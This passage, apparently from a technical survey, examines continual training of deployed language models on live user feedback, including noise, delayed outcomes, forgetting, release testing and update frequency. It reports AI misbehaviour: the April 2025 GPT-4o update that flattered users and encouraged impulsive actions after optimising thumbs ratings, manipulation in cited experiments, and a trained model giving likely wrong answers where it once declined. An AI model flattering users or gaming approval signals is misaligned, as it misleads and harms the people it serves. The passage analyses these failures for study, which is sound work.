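An acceptance rate can also rise because a model makes only the safest suggestions. The share of users' code that came from the model is a partial check on this. It rose too, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.1% to 40.6% outside, so more selective suggestions are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

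The model also has to learn from empty examples, where the programmer wanted no suggestion. But predicting nothing is easy, and too many of these examples made the model reluctant to suggest anything. At 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten with code worked best, and larger datasets needed a smaller proportion of empty examples.

A programmer's final code is more informative than a rejection, but it isn't always right. Dong, Liang and colleagues note that people leave quick workarounds in place, which then become training targets. If a programmer accepts a flawed suggestion unchanged, the model can also train on its own mistake.

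### Lessons without a reward

Sometimes the only feedback is a text description of what happened. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft propose a method that needs no reward. The model reads records of its own earlier sessions and writes down general lessons, such as a rule it inferred or a strategy that worked. The training software then gives the lessons to a frozen copy of the model and trains the original to match the copy's probabilities without seeing the lessons. The original writes the responses used in this training, so the data are on-policy. The improved model then goes back into use, and its new sessions supply more lessons.

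The lessons mattered more than the records. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.5% of the test puzzles at first:

| What the model learned from | In the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records of earlier games | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Lessons extracted from them | 18.2% | 21.4% |

On another game, a 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with lessons from its own sessions (31.1%) than with lessons from a larger model's sessions (22.7%). Dong, Ye and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies may have been too difficult for the smaller one. Training on the model's own responses also largely preserved its ability to follow instructions, which declined when the model trained on responses from the copy that had the lessons.

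The evidence comes from two small text games, not from live users. A game gives accurate feedback on whether a move was legal or the player fell into a hole, but a user may be mistaken, leave before the outcome is known, or praise an answer that later proves wrong. The method doesn't separately check whether a lesson is true before training it into the weights.

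## Does training on the newest feedback come at the expense of lasting quality?

Retraining a model every few hours on users' reactions can reduce its quality in three ways. An update can fit chance patterns in the latest batch, favour reactions that arrive within minutes over outcomes that take weeks to appear, or overwrite skills that the batch doesn't use. Collecting more feedback before each update reduces the chance patterns, but it doesn't correct misleading reactions or protect skills that nobody is testing.

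### How much of a batch is noise?

If users react to 0.1% of messages, about the rate of hearts at Meta, a million messages bring about 1,000 reactions. The standard error of a count of rare, independent events is roughly its square root, which here is 32, or 3.2% of the count. Comparing two checkpoints on a million messages each combines the noise from both, giving a standard error of 4.5%. A real improvement must therefore be around 9% to stand out from chance at the usual 95% level. With about 77 million messages per checkpoint, the test would detect a 1% improvement only half the time.

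Real feedback is noisier because one person's reactions resemble each other. If each user sends 20 messages and the correlation between their reactions is 0.1, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the 3.2% becomes 5.4%. Picking the best of several checkpoints also adds error. Among five equally good checkpoints, the highest-scoring one will look about 3.7% better than average by chance, even if reactions are independent.

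The same noise enters the weights. Take a single setting, such as how readily the model asks a question before acting. Let $\theta_k$ be its value after $k$ updates and $x_k$ the value that best fits the latest batch, which scatters around the true optimum with standard deviation $\sigma$. If each update moves the setting a fraction $a$ of the way towards $x_k$, then

$$\theta_{k+1}=(1-a)\,\theta_k+a\,x_k$$

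In the long run, the variance $v$ of the setting stops changing, so $v=(1-a)^2v+a^2\sigma^2$. The remaining error is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{a/(2-a)}$. The table assumes one update every five hours, as with Cursor's Composer:

| Fraction moved per update | Remaining noise, relative to one batch | Time to absorb half of a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | One update |
| 0.1 | 23% | 1.4 days |
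| 0.01 | 7% | 14 days |

A batch four times as large halves $\sigma$, but takes four times as long to collect from the same number of users. If the step is also four times as large, the remaining noise is almost the same as before. Larger batches, like smaller steps, therefore reduce the remaining noise only when the weights average over more feedback, which makes the model slower to follow real changes.

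Some variation is systematic. A five-hour batch over-represents users who are awake at the time, and a bigger batch from the same five hours has the same bias. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, count daily and seasonal cycles among the reasons deployed systems should keep learning. But a model that follows a daily cycle too closely has to relearn the same thing every day, so it is better to average such patterns over at least one full cycle.

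### Reactions that arrive before the outcome

A programmer can accept an edit in seconds and discover three weeks later that it broke something. If training uses only what is known five hours after an edit, later failures count as successes. Suppose a quick patch fails 20% of the time, with every failure appearing after the first day, while a careful edit fails 10% of the time, with every failure appearing immediately. In the five-hour data, the patch succeeds 100% of the time and the careful edit 90%, but the true rates are 80% and 90%. Collecting five-hour data from more users would only make developers more confident in the wrong ranking.

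Waiting for the outcome also creates a problem, because responses are old by the time the model trains on them. With an update every five hours, a response whose result arrives after 30 days is 144 updates old. Some methods have worked with samples about that old, but in small models with a reliable verifier.

Late outcomes are also weaker evidence about any one response. Whether someone still uses an assistant after a month depends on hundreds of replies and on much else in that person's life. Detecting a rise in the return rate from 50% to 50.1% takes about two million users in each group. A delayed reward can be closer to what developers want, but it is noisier and more out of date.

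### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of quick reactions misleading a company is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, developers tested many small changes separately, combined them and evaluated the result.

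OpenAI's April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model did well in most offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time but had no release test for it. The model's measurements were good, and the company released it despite the testers' impressions.

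The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. But OpenAI had released new weights, as the AI newsletter Interconnects points out, so the fault was not only in the instructions. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got it back first and paying users later on 29 April.

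OpenAI can confirm this sequence of events, the added reward and the missing test from its own records. Its explanation of the cause is less certain, and the company calls it an "early assessment". It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The post reports no comparison run without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

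OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The later post treats feedback as one of several possible causes.

Changes to the reward that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the original reward scores a flattering reply 0.30 below an honest one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.12. Any one change leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.18, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.06, so the optimiser starts to reinforce flattery.

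OpenAI's A/B test of the combined model was not an independent check, because its measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. A model that had learned to earn approval would be expected to do well on those ratings. Interconnects suggests that sycophancy may arise when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. If so, ratings from other people might help, but more ratings from the same users would not.

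After the rollback, OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. The post gives no results. Return visits are a less hasty judgement than a thumbs-up, but people may also return because they have become dependent, and OpenAI admits in the same post that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency.

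### Does online training overwrite older skills?

Researchers have known since the 1980s that a neural network can lose old skills when it learns new ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that online training causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on examples from other sources.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in separate runs on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The language models' old skills included general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and programming, and the robot's old skill was opening and closing drawers. Online training used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, without a KL penalty.

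To avoid favoring a method that had simply learned less, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With online training, scores on the old tasks stayed nearly unchanged as the new skill improved. Supervised models that did equally well on the new task had lost much more on the old ones, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss. In chemistry, supervised models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off, so a larger model did not avoid it.

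The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\right]$$

This divergence reverses the direction of the usual KL penalty and is large when the trained model has become unlikely to write what the starting model would have written. A curve based on it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. In the small network, the divergence in the usual direction explained 93%, changes in activations about half, and the size of the weight changes 34%.

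On-policy training produces a small divergence because it can only reinforce outputs the policy already produces. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 20% and a wrong answer 40%. Rewarding correctness raises A and B together, to about 66% and 33%, with 1% left for the wrong answer. Supervised examples that always use B might push B to 98%. Both models are 99% accurate, but the divergence from the starting model is about 1.2 with the reward and 2.6 with the supervised examples.

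Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training reaches the successful policy closest to the starting one. The proof measures closeness by KL divergence in the usual direction, although the other direction predicted forgetting best, and real neural networks don't meet its conditions. The proof explains why training tends to stay close to the starting policy, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular run will.

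Several experiments support the explanation that staying close to the starting model protects old skills. Training only on the policy's own correct answers, without pushing down wrong ones, preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did, while an offline method that learned from wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results count against the view of Lai and colleagues (2025) that learning from failures is what protects old skills. In the digit experiment, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise divergence from the starting model forgot even less than reinforcement learning.

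Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a shift on the new task damages unrelated skills. They also did not test online training on stale samples, which matters for live feedback whenever the model has changed since users reacted.

### Results on sequences of tasks

A deployed model goes through many rounds of training, and small amounts of forgetting can add up. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) therefore argues that developers should measure forgetting across the whole series of training stages, not only after each one.

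Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, tried this with Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text. They trained each model on medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, one after another. They chose recent datasets to limit contamination, which could hide forgetting. The table shows average accuracy on the five tasks, measured just after the model learned each one and again at the end:

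| Method | 4 billion parameters, after each task | 4 billion, at the end | 8 billion, after each task | 8 billion, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 62.6% | 42.6% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 66.1% | 56.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | not reported | not reported |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 69.4% | 55.6% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 67.5% |

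Over a sequence of five tasks, GRPO and GSPO lost 10 to 14 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning lost 20 to 22. Online training therefore kept its advantage, but forgetting was still substantial. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on 11 benchmarks outside the sequence also fell, from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the usual KL penalty limits learning without reliably improving the final result. On the 4-billion-parameter model and a 2-billion-parameter one, the penalty reduced the drop in score between the two measurements. But the models also learned less, so the final score was higher on one and lower on the other. They also say that *RL's Razor* credits this penalty for the reduced forgetting, although its main runs didn't use one.

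Their objection to the penalty is that it measures drift on new prompts, whereas forgetting happens on old ones. They prove a limit on how far the average reward on an old task can fall:

$$|\text{change in reward}|\leq B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token from the old policy to the new one, measured on the old task. For responses of 1,000 tokens, a reward between 0 and 1 and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, the limit is 0.22. This limit is too loose to be a good forecast, but it shows that developers need to control divergence on the old task.

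The two findings are compatible. *RL's Razor* compared many ways to learn a single task, and the ones that changed the policy more on the new task's prompts also caused more forgetting. This doesn't imply that keeping the policy unchanged on puzzle prompts will preserve what it learned about navigation.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports a more favourable result for robot models. Models that follow instructions in everyday language learned a sequence of tasks with little forgetting and no special protection against it. This required on-policy training, a large pretrained model and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Removing any of these led to catastrophic forgetting.

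### Replay, averaging, anchors and delayed rewards

The usual remedies address different problems:

| Remedy | Noise in the latest batch | Misleading quick reactions | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying old data | Little effect | No, unless late outcomes have come in | Yes, for the skills replayed |
| Averaging weights | Reduces it | No | Partly |
| Anchoring to an older checkpoint | Limits its effect | Only slows the damage | Yes, if the anchor protects old tasks |
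| Delayed rewards | Usually makes it worse | Yes, if the outcome is well chosen | No |

*Replay* mixes old prompts into each new batch. If the new task's gradient points partly against the old task's, with a cosine of −0.25 between them and equal lengths, a replay share of $\rho$ stops the immediate loss when

$$(1-\rho)(-0.25)+\rho\geq 0$$

which gives a share of at least 20%. In practice, developers may no longer have the old data. Luo and colleagues cite privacy and efficiency, and *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) notes that the original pretraining data are commonly unavailable.

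Replay also has limits in online training. With GRPO, replaying an old prompt does nothing to prevent forgetting until the policy starts to fail on it. With live feedback, the user who judged the old response can't judge the new one, so developers need a reward model to stand in for that user. Replay also can't fix a reward that encourages bad behavior. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, adding safety examples did little to stop manipulation.

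*Weight averaging* blends the new checkpoint with an older one. If each task's loss grows with the square of the distance from its best weights, a halfway blend keeps 75% of the improvement on the new task and suffers 25% of the decline on the old one. Real networks follow this rule only roughly, and blending did not fix the worst runs in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Blending each release only with the previous one amounts to taking smaller steps, so the model can still drift far over many releases.

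The choice of checkpoint also matters for anchoring. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance the policy moves. If every update moves the policy in the same direction by a divergence of 0.0001, the change from the previous release always looks negligible. After 100 updates, or about three weeks at five hours each, the total divergence is about 1. Test scores can also decline too gradually to notice between releases. A loss of 0.2 points per release can look acceptable each time and still add up to 20 points over 100 releases, so developers also need to compare with a fixed older checkpoint.

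CPO, the method in the last row of Luo and colleagues' results, limits changes to selected weights instead of to the policy's probabilities. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most, on the assumption that the task depends on them. During later tasks, it penalizes those weights in proportion to how far they move from the previous checkpoint. It needs no old data and little extra computation.

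Both the choice of weights and the form of the penalty mattered. On the 4-billion-parameter model, marking weights at random gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, almost the same as GSPO alone. A penalty on the squared distance gave 57.4%, compared with 67.3% for CPO. A squared penalty pulls less strongly on smaller movements, so many small changes can add up.

CPO's result is compatible with the finding that the size of weight changes predicts forgetting poorly, because CPO restrains particular weights and Luo and colleagues confirmed that it reduced the policy's drift on old tasks. The protection was uneven, however. CPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on the 11 outside benchmarks to 64.3%, above its starting level, but the model's score on one set of questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

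Developers can also keep supervised examples closer to what the model already writes. ReDraft edits the policy's own failed response using an expert's answer and keeps the result only if it passes verification. It regenerates these examples during training so that they stay close to what the current policy writes. This follows the same logic as *RL's Razor*, and it may suit tasks where online training is too slow. *TSRL* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning typically needs substantially more interaction data because its signal is sparse and delayed.

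Of the four remedies in the table, only *delayed rewards* directly correct a misleading quick reaction. Developers can still train on quick signals and use the slower outcomes to decide whether to keep a release, or they can fit a model that predicts the late outcome from early evidence. That prediction can fail like any other proxy, as hearts did at Meta.

### How much is known about months of live updates?

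Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed model should never stop learning. Its environment keeps changing, partly because of the model's own actions, and no finite training run can cover every situation it will encounter. If the product still receives a usable reward, they argue, freezing the model wastes it. This is a good reason to keep adapting, but it doesn't settle whether the model should adapt to feedback from the last five hours or the last five months.

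Their only example of a deployed language model is Cursor Tab, and the published figures compare one new model with its predecessor. The figures do not show how the model's older skills changed over hundreds of updates, or what later happened to the code users accepted. Another of their examples, Lyft, has used online reinforcement learning to match drivers with riders since 2021 and credits it with more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. This is evidence that continual learning can be profitable, but a matching system does not have a broad set of language skills to lose.

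Tencent's code-suggestion system improved over five months, but it used supervised learning and its developers kept changing the process. The controlled experiments on forgetting cover one new task, or a few in sequence, with rewards that don't depend on users' moods. A convincing test of live updates would keep a random group of users on a frozen checkpoint for months, compare later outcomes as well as immediate reactions, and retest every release on the same set of older tasks. None of the public accounts from OpenAI, Cursor or Meta includes such a comparison.

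## What does continual updating cost, and how often is it worth doing?

Generating rollouts usually takes about half the time of a training update, or more. For a product that learns from its users, the harder work comes after training, when developers have to test each new checkpoint, release it and sometimes withdraw it. How often to update depends mainly on how much work this takes and how quickly an old model loses value.

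### How long each stage takes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical times for one PPO update of a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 graphics processors:

| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Generating 128 responses | 30–45 |
| Scoring them with a reward model | 5–8 |
| Computing the reference model's probabilities | 4–6 |
| Updating the weights | 8–12 |
| Sending the new weights to the samplers | 0–3 |

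Generation accounts for a little over 60% of the total, and its share is similar in measured runs. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) timed the first 60 updates of a synchronous GRPO run with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using prompt and response lengths from real traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Generation took 49% of the time, and 58% with longer responses.

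The number of rollouts affects training time more than anything else. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), which used a 14-billion-parameter model on 64 processors, updating the weights took 104 to 115 seconds with every method, and only the generation time varied much. DAPO, which samples extra responses to replace prompts that give no learning signal, took about 1.5 times as long per step as the paper's own method.

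If generation and training run at the same time on separate processors, each update takes as long as the slower stage rather than the two combined, which at most halves the time. *What Broke & Why* puts the usual saving at 25% to 50% and rejects claims of a three- to fivefold speed-up. The larger gain that Li, Ling and colleagues measured probably came from no longer waiting for the slowest response in each batch.

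*Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a full set of timings for an asynchronous run in which one machine trained and three generated. A batch took 763 seconds to generate and 288 seconds to train on. Saving the new weights, converting them to the samplers' format and loading them took another 182 seconds. With no queue, the staleness of a batch in updates is about

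$$\frac{763+182}{288}\approx 3.3$$

Generation accounts for 2.7 of this and moving the weights for 0.6. The samplers stop only for the 74-second loading step, so they spend about 91% of their time generating.

None of these timings includes collecting feedback from users or testing and releasing the new version. Cursor's five-hour cycle does, but Jackson and colleagues don't say how long each stage takes. They say the live signal is noisy and needs large batches. A product with fewer users would therefore need longer to collect enough feedback for each update.

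### Sending a trillion weights

*What Broke & Why* says that transferring weights is not a bottleneck. Moving 27 gigabytes took 0.019 seconds over the fast links between processors in one machine, and would take about a second over a slower connection. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *SparseRL-Sync* that the transfer can become a dominant bottleneck. Both can be right, because transfer time depends on the size of the model and the speed of the network.

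A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits. At 100 gigabits a second, sending it takes 160 seconds. If only 1% of the weights have changed, the training software can send just those, each with an index for its position. With two bytes for the value and four for the index, 10 billion changed weights take up 60 gigabytes, which takes about 5 seconds to send.

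The 1% figure is realistic. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that each update left about 99% of the BF16 weights unchanged in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After eight updates, more than 98% of the weights were still the same.

Rounding explains this, since nearly every weight does receive a gradient. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, the usual optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly that amount in each update. But a weight stored in BF16 changes only if the update is at least about 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004, or 13 times the update. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, FP32, where small changes add up until they alter the rounded BF16 value.

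Hu and colleagues confirmed the effect of precision on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The table shows the share of weights that changed between transfers in a GRPO run:

| Number format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| FP32 | 99.5% |
| FP16 | 2.4% |
| BF16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

In BF16, at least 98% of weights stayed the same in models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. The changes were spread across almost the whole network, so skipping unchanged blocks would save very little.

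If a fraction $\rho$ of the weights changes, sending them with their indices reduces the data by a factor of

$$\frac{2}{6\rho}=\frac{1}{3\rho}$$

The method shrinks the data by a factor of 33 when 1% of the weights have changed, but saves nothing once a third have changed. It therefore works best with frequent transfers, so that few weights change between them. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which 5% to 30% of weights changed between more widely spaced checkpoints. At 30%, the data would shrink by only a tenth.

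On 128 processors without a fast network, Hu and colleagues cut the transfer time for a 106-billion-parameter model from 45.6 to 2.26 seconds. The samplers received the same weights as with a full transfer. The benefit is greatest when the machines are far apart. Miahi and Belilovsky report that an earlier project took an average of 14 minutes to send a 32-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. In their own run over the public internet, they sent 108 megabytes per update of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of 14 gigabytes. However, *AReaL-DTE* (2026) points out that several of these systems keep an extra copy of the weights to find out what has changed.

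For a product that releases a checkpoint every five hours, even a full 160-second transfer takes less than 1% of the cycle. Sparse transfers make large training runs faster and let developers use distant machines, but they hardly affect how often a new version can reach users.

### What more training buys

The return on extra training shrinks as a run goes on. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring this, where one GPU-hour is an hour on one graphics processor. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training prompts, they fitted the accuracy $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ with

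$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that produces half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply accuracy rises.

In one study, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted accuracy on held-out problems over the rest of the run. Developers can therefore sometimes tell early whether a long run is worth paying for.

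Computing the model's last layer in FP32, which reduces the training-inference mismatch, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Advantage normalisation and prompt order mainly affected how quickly the run approached its ceiling. A larger model can help more than either kind of change. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a much larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. When a run is close to its ceiling, a better method or a larger model is likely to be more worthwhile than further updates.

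Later work makes the ceiling look less certain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted its runs with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. Only its smallest model, with 20 million parameters, gave enough data to determine a curve with a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that both the line and the curve fit the measured range, and that the training data and the test determine which one predicts better.

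A made-up example shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose accuracy starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 10,000 GPU-hours and $B$ is 1:

| GPU-hours | Curve with a ceiling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 40,000 | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| 80,000 | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| 160,000 | 57.6% | 66.7% |

The two curves agree at every point in the table up to 20,000 hours. The last doubling then adds 2 percentage points on one curve and almost 7 on the other. With ordinary measurement noise, developers would have to train well past the midpoint to find out which curve applies.

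Both kinds of curve also assume that the run is stable. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that most runs followed a curve with a ceiling, but unstable runs did not. For those, it used the best score before the collapse instead. The curves describe repeated training on the same prompts, whereas in live-feedback training users keep supplying new ones. A flat curve is therefore a good reason to stop repeating old data, but it can't be used to estimate how much next month's feedback would improve the model.

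### What a release check can miss

If a model answers half of 500 test questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{500}}\approx 2.2\text{ percentage points}$$

Testing the new and previous checkpoints on separate sets of 500 questions gives a standard error of 3.2 points for the difference in their scores. The new checkpoint would have to score about 6 points lower for the drop to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level.

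Giving both checkpoints the same questions makes the test more sensitive, because only the questions they disagree on affect the difference in their scores. If they disagree on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, the standard error of that difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 10% disagreement on 500 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points.

Release tests can still miss small losses. Suppose a product's model is updated every five hours and loses 0.1 points each time, or about 3.4 points in a week. Even if successive checkpoints disagree on only 2% of questions, a test would need about 77,000 questions to detect a single 0.1-point loss half the time. At 10,000 tokens per answer, that is 770 million tokens for every release. Comparing the latest checkpoint with one from a week earlier takes far fewer questions. If those two disagree on 10% of questions, a 500-question test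 has about a two-thirds chance of detecting the 3.4-point loss, but by then users have had a declining model for a week.

Adding more tests makes false alarms more likely. If developers run 20 independent benchmarks, and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates, about 64% of harmless updates will fail at least one. Developers then have to hold back harmless updates or tolerate larger drops in benchmark scores.

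A model can also get worse without its accuracy score falling much. Tu and colleagues compared models on factual questions that they could decline to answer. An ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a version trained to reason with reinforcement learning left only 63. On the questions that both answered, their accuracy was almost the same (17.4% and 17.1%). The trained model therefore mostly replaced "I don't know" with an answer, and many of those answers were likely wrong. A test that counts only correct answers would show no harm, or even an improvement. Tu and colleagues recommend tracking how often the model declines and how well its confidence matches its accuracy, and testing instruction following separately.

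Results from one model are a poor guide to which skills, beyond the one being trained, need testing in another model. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

### The case for updating continually

Behdin and colleagues recommend continual learning when a product still receives a usable reward after release, its performance declines if nobody intervenes, and periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. A program that has already solved its task doesn't need it, and they give the example of a checkers engine that provably plays perfectly.

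A system that keeps updating needs more supervision than a fixed one. Developers should monitor it in use, keep a fallback policy ready and test how it responds to artificial changes before release. Before releasing its matching system worldwide, Lyft ran *switchback experiments*, which alternate between two policies in the live service and compare the results. The system's developers admitted that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself.

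One objection to continual updating is that periodic retraining already lets a system adapt. Behdin and colleagues reply that people then decide when and how the model changes, and may notice a decline late. The researchers concede that retraining can count as continual learning if the system itself triggers it. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether people or the system should decide when to update, rather than how often the weights change.

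Another objection is that developers can test a fixed model more thoroughly. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed model becomes less safe as the world changes, unless people step in. But monthly releases also adapt to change, and they leave time for review. Behdin and colleagues also limit their argument to products with a trustworthy reward, which excludes many uses of language models. Hearts at Meta and thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI were plentiful but were poor guides to quality.

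### The case for infrequent releases

A careful safety review can take longer than a checkpoint stays in use. If experts spent a week reviewing one version of a model that updates every five hours, 33 newer versions would have followed it before they finished. Their findings might still apply, but they would have to show that the model had not changed in the relevant ways. A review also helps only if developers act on it. OpenAI did not act on its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

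Frequent updates also make faults harder to reproduce. *WAR* (2026) notes that synchronous training makes debugging and reproducibility easier. In an asynchronous run, the data depend on which responses finish first, and users' live reactions cannot be collected again under the same conditions. To trace a fault, developers need the exact checkpoint, the data that produced it and the reward code in use at the time. Storing a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model every five hours would take about 67 terabytes a week, although storing only the changes could take considerably less. Keeping users' conversations for the same purpose creates a privacy risk.

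Some users depend on a model behaving consistently. A company may have written prompts to suit the model's current behaviour and checked the results by hand. If each update changed how the model handles 0.5% of that company's requests, a week of updates every five hours would change the handling of about 15% of them at least once, even if the model's average quality improved. Developers can offer these customers a frozen version, but they must then run and maintain two models.

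### Choosing an interval

A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. Let $K$ be the full cost of one release, including review and the expected harm from a bad update. Suppose a model that is $t$ days old loses $rt$ dollars of value a day because it is out of date. With a release every $T$ days, the average daily cost is

$$\frac{K}{T}+\frac{rT}{2}$$

This is lowest when $T=\sqrt{2K/r}$. The table uses invented costs, with $r$ at $1,000:

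| Release procedure | Cost per release | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full review that catches every bad update | $50,000 | 10 days |
| Automated tests costing $500, with a 1% chance of $1 million in harm | $10,500 | 4.6 days |
| The same tests, with a rollback that limits the harm to $50,000 | $1,000 | 1.4 days |

Because of the square root, releases have to become 100 times cheaper before it pays to make them ten times as often. The result also depends on how much damage a bad update can do. If it could do $100 million in damage, each automated release would have an expected cost of about $1 million, and the full review would be much cheaper. In a field that hardly changes, $r$ is close to zero and there is little reason to update at all.

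Frequent updates make more sense when feedback is fast enough to reveal a bad update before it does much damage, errors do little harm, and updates are easy to roll back. Code suggestions meet all three conditions, since a programmer sees a poor suggestion at once and can ignore it. Medical advice meets almost none of them, because a mistake can be serious and may take months to appear.

Agents fall in between, and they may move towards the cautious end. Jackson and colleagues say Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent, but clearer because the user judges a finished result. Also, restoring an old checkpoint can't recover a file that an agent has deleted or recall a message it has sent.

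Developers can train more often than they release. They can keep training on new feedback, test the results on a small share of users who have agreed to it, and give everyone else a version that has passed a full review. This delays improvements for most users and makes some of the feedback off-policy, but it is probably worthwhile for products whose mistakes are serious or slow to appear.
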